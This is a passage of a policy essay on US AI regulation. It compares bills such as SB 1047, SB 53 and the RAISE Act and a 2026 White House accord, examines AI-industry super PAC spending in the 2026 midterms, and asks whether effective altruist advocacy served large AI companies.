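| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode sponsored it | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously positive after changes | State agency dropped, lawsuits before harm limited | Developers spending over $100 million on training |
| SB 53 (2025) | Encode co-sponsored it; Redwood and others in support | Anthropic for; business lobbies against or seeking changes | Audits dropped, top fine cut by 90% | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue |
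| RAISE Act (signed 2025) | Encode in support | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version; investors behind Leading the Future against | Ban on dangerous releases dropped, fines cut | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Federal pre-emption | Encode and others against the 2025 ban | OpenAI and Meta want to avoid state rules; Anthropic supports state laws | Senate removed the 2025 ban; White House proposed a new framework | People whom state laws protect, if federal rules are weaker |
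| White House accord (2026) | None known to have shaped it | Six companies signed | Voluntary from the start | The companies, if they keep their promises |

### Who gets to check the companies

The fifth measure in the table, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors to supervise the work, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

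Critics call this self-regulation. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik likewise considers the government regulation that the big AI companies propose "tantamount to self-regulation".

The criticism is fair. A year earlier, business lobbies had helped remove compulsory audits from SB 53. Now the companies have agreed to audits that they can stop whenever they like. An outside auditor is better than none, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it with a more forgiving one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that wanted high ratings for risky mortgage securities could go to another agency. The accord can't be blamed on effective altruism, though, because the administration was attacking the movement in the same month.

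As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate a defence against some lawsuits. If certifiers competed for customers, each would have had a reason to be lenient, and people harmed by a certified model would have found it harder to win compensation. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence.

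An AI company has more to gain from a system like SB 813's than from a list of auditors it can't influence, so movement-funded groups that want outside evaluation should care as much about who chooses and pays the evaluator as about whether a law requires evaluation.

### Spending in the 2026 elections

Two networks carried the industry's disagreements into the midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light national rules, and Public First, which two former members of Congress founded to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) gives their spending and results. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the largest donations and the cost of the networks' biggest contest, which was over Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who co-wrote the RAISE Act.

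| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores race | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

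Other counts are lower than the networks' own totals, perhaps because those totals include campaigns for governor and issue advertisements. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal filings to calculate that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's alone. Stan cites a tracker's count of $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Announced sums also need checking, because Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

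Anthropic says that neither of its two $20 million gifts can be used to influence an election. But the nonprofit can still run advertisements about AI policy that praise a politician's record, and Anthropic's money frees other donors' money for elections. The network also doesn't name all its donors. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* found that Anthropic had provided half of the $80 million that the nonprofit had raised, which leaves $40 million for elections. Public First's $63 million exceeds that amount, so it must include money from elsewhere, such as gifts directly to its super PACs, or spending that doesn't legally count as electoral.

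Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PACs, and several Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. The best-documented money on the side of stricter rules therefore comes from an AI company and its staff, which makes it harder for effective altruists to present that side as independent of the industry.

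Leading the Future's record of 41 wins is weak evidence of its influence, because it spent mostly on safe seats. It helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not gain an ally. Two linked committees then spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the network's largest spending on a competitive race, and the candidate lost. Wiener won a seat in Congress with help from Public First.

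Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he later endorsed state AI regulation.

But opponents of regulation don't need to win many elections. A federal law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a few friendly senators can block it or demand changes. The super PACs are also only part of these donors' political spending. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions over the election cycle at $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

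The Stanford Review reports donations on the other side, with Anthropic ranking second among contributors to Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and first among contributors to Jay Obernolte, who introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act the same day. Companies can't legally give their own money to federal candidates, so such rankings normally combine gifts from employees and from an employee-funded committee. The donations may have made the two lawmakers more willing to listen to Anthropic, but they don't show that it wrote either bill or that effective altruists directed the money.

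### Why the companies disagree

AI companies earn money in different ways, so the same rule costs them different amounts. Meta has published many of its models, so rules about what others do with a model are especially awkward for it. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many startups as well as OpenAI, and a rule that slows AI development threatens all these investments. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may pay more for a supplier they consider careful. It also already publishes a safety policy, so a law requiring one costs it less than it costs a rival without one.

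Beliefs also influence both sides. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety, and they hired many people who agreed. The investors behind Leading the Future think strict rules would hold back a useful technology and help China. They would also lose money under such rules, but that doesn't make their belief insincere.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports that Anthropic's critics accuse it of using regulation to hold back competitors. They may be right about its motives, but the public can still benefit from the regulation. A carmaker that already fits airbags in every car would profit from a law that forced its competitors to do the same, and the competitors' customers would be safer. But Anthropic's support doesn't show that a law is good, because the company could be backing a weak law to avoid a stronger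 one.

A better test is whether a company supports duties that would be expensive for it. In June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory tests by outside auditors and said governments should be able to stop the release of dangerous models. These proposals go well beyond what Anthropic accepted in 2024, when it wanted government to have fewer powers to act before harm occurred. If Anthropic lobbies for a bill with the powers Amodei proposed, and keeps supporting it when one of its own releases might be delayed, the accusation of self-interest will be much harder to sustain. Critics will have a strong case, however, if Anthropic praises the bill after the audits have been removed.

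### Which form of the claim fits

The simplest form of the claim that this work served large AI companies doesn't hold in California, in New York or at the federal level. Most of the largest companies opposed the strongest bill, the thresholds exempted small developers, and the main amendments reduced the duties on large ones. The laws that effective altruists helped to pass don't create an industry with a few closely watched companies, though some effective altruists may still prefer one.

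A subtler version of the claim fits the evidence much better. Companies and their lobbyists resisted rules that could stop a release, and became more willing to accept rules that mostly require companies to publish their own plans. The companies now promise audits on terms they control, while several of them push to remove the states' power to require more. This outcome serves the industry's interests, but business lobbies and investors did much more to bring it about than effective altruists did.

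The movement's allies still share some responsibility, because they kept supporting SB 53 after it lost its audits and most of its penalties. They could reasonably have thought that a weak law was better than another veto. The law gives the public some information and the state a basis for a stronger law later. But if they keep defending it as adequate, they will help the companies avoid that stronger law.
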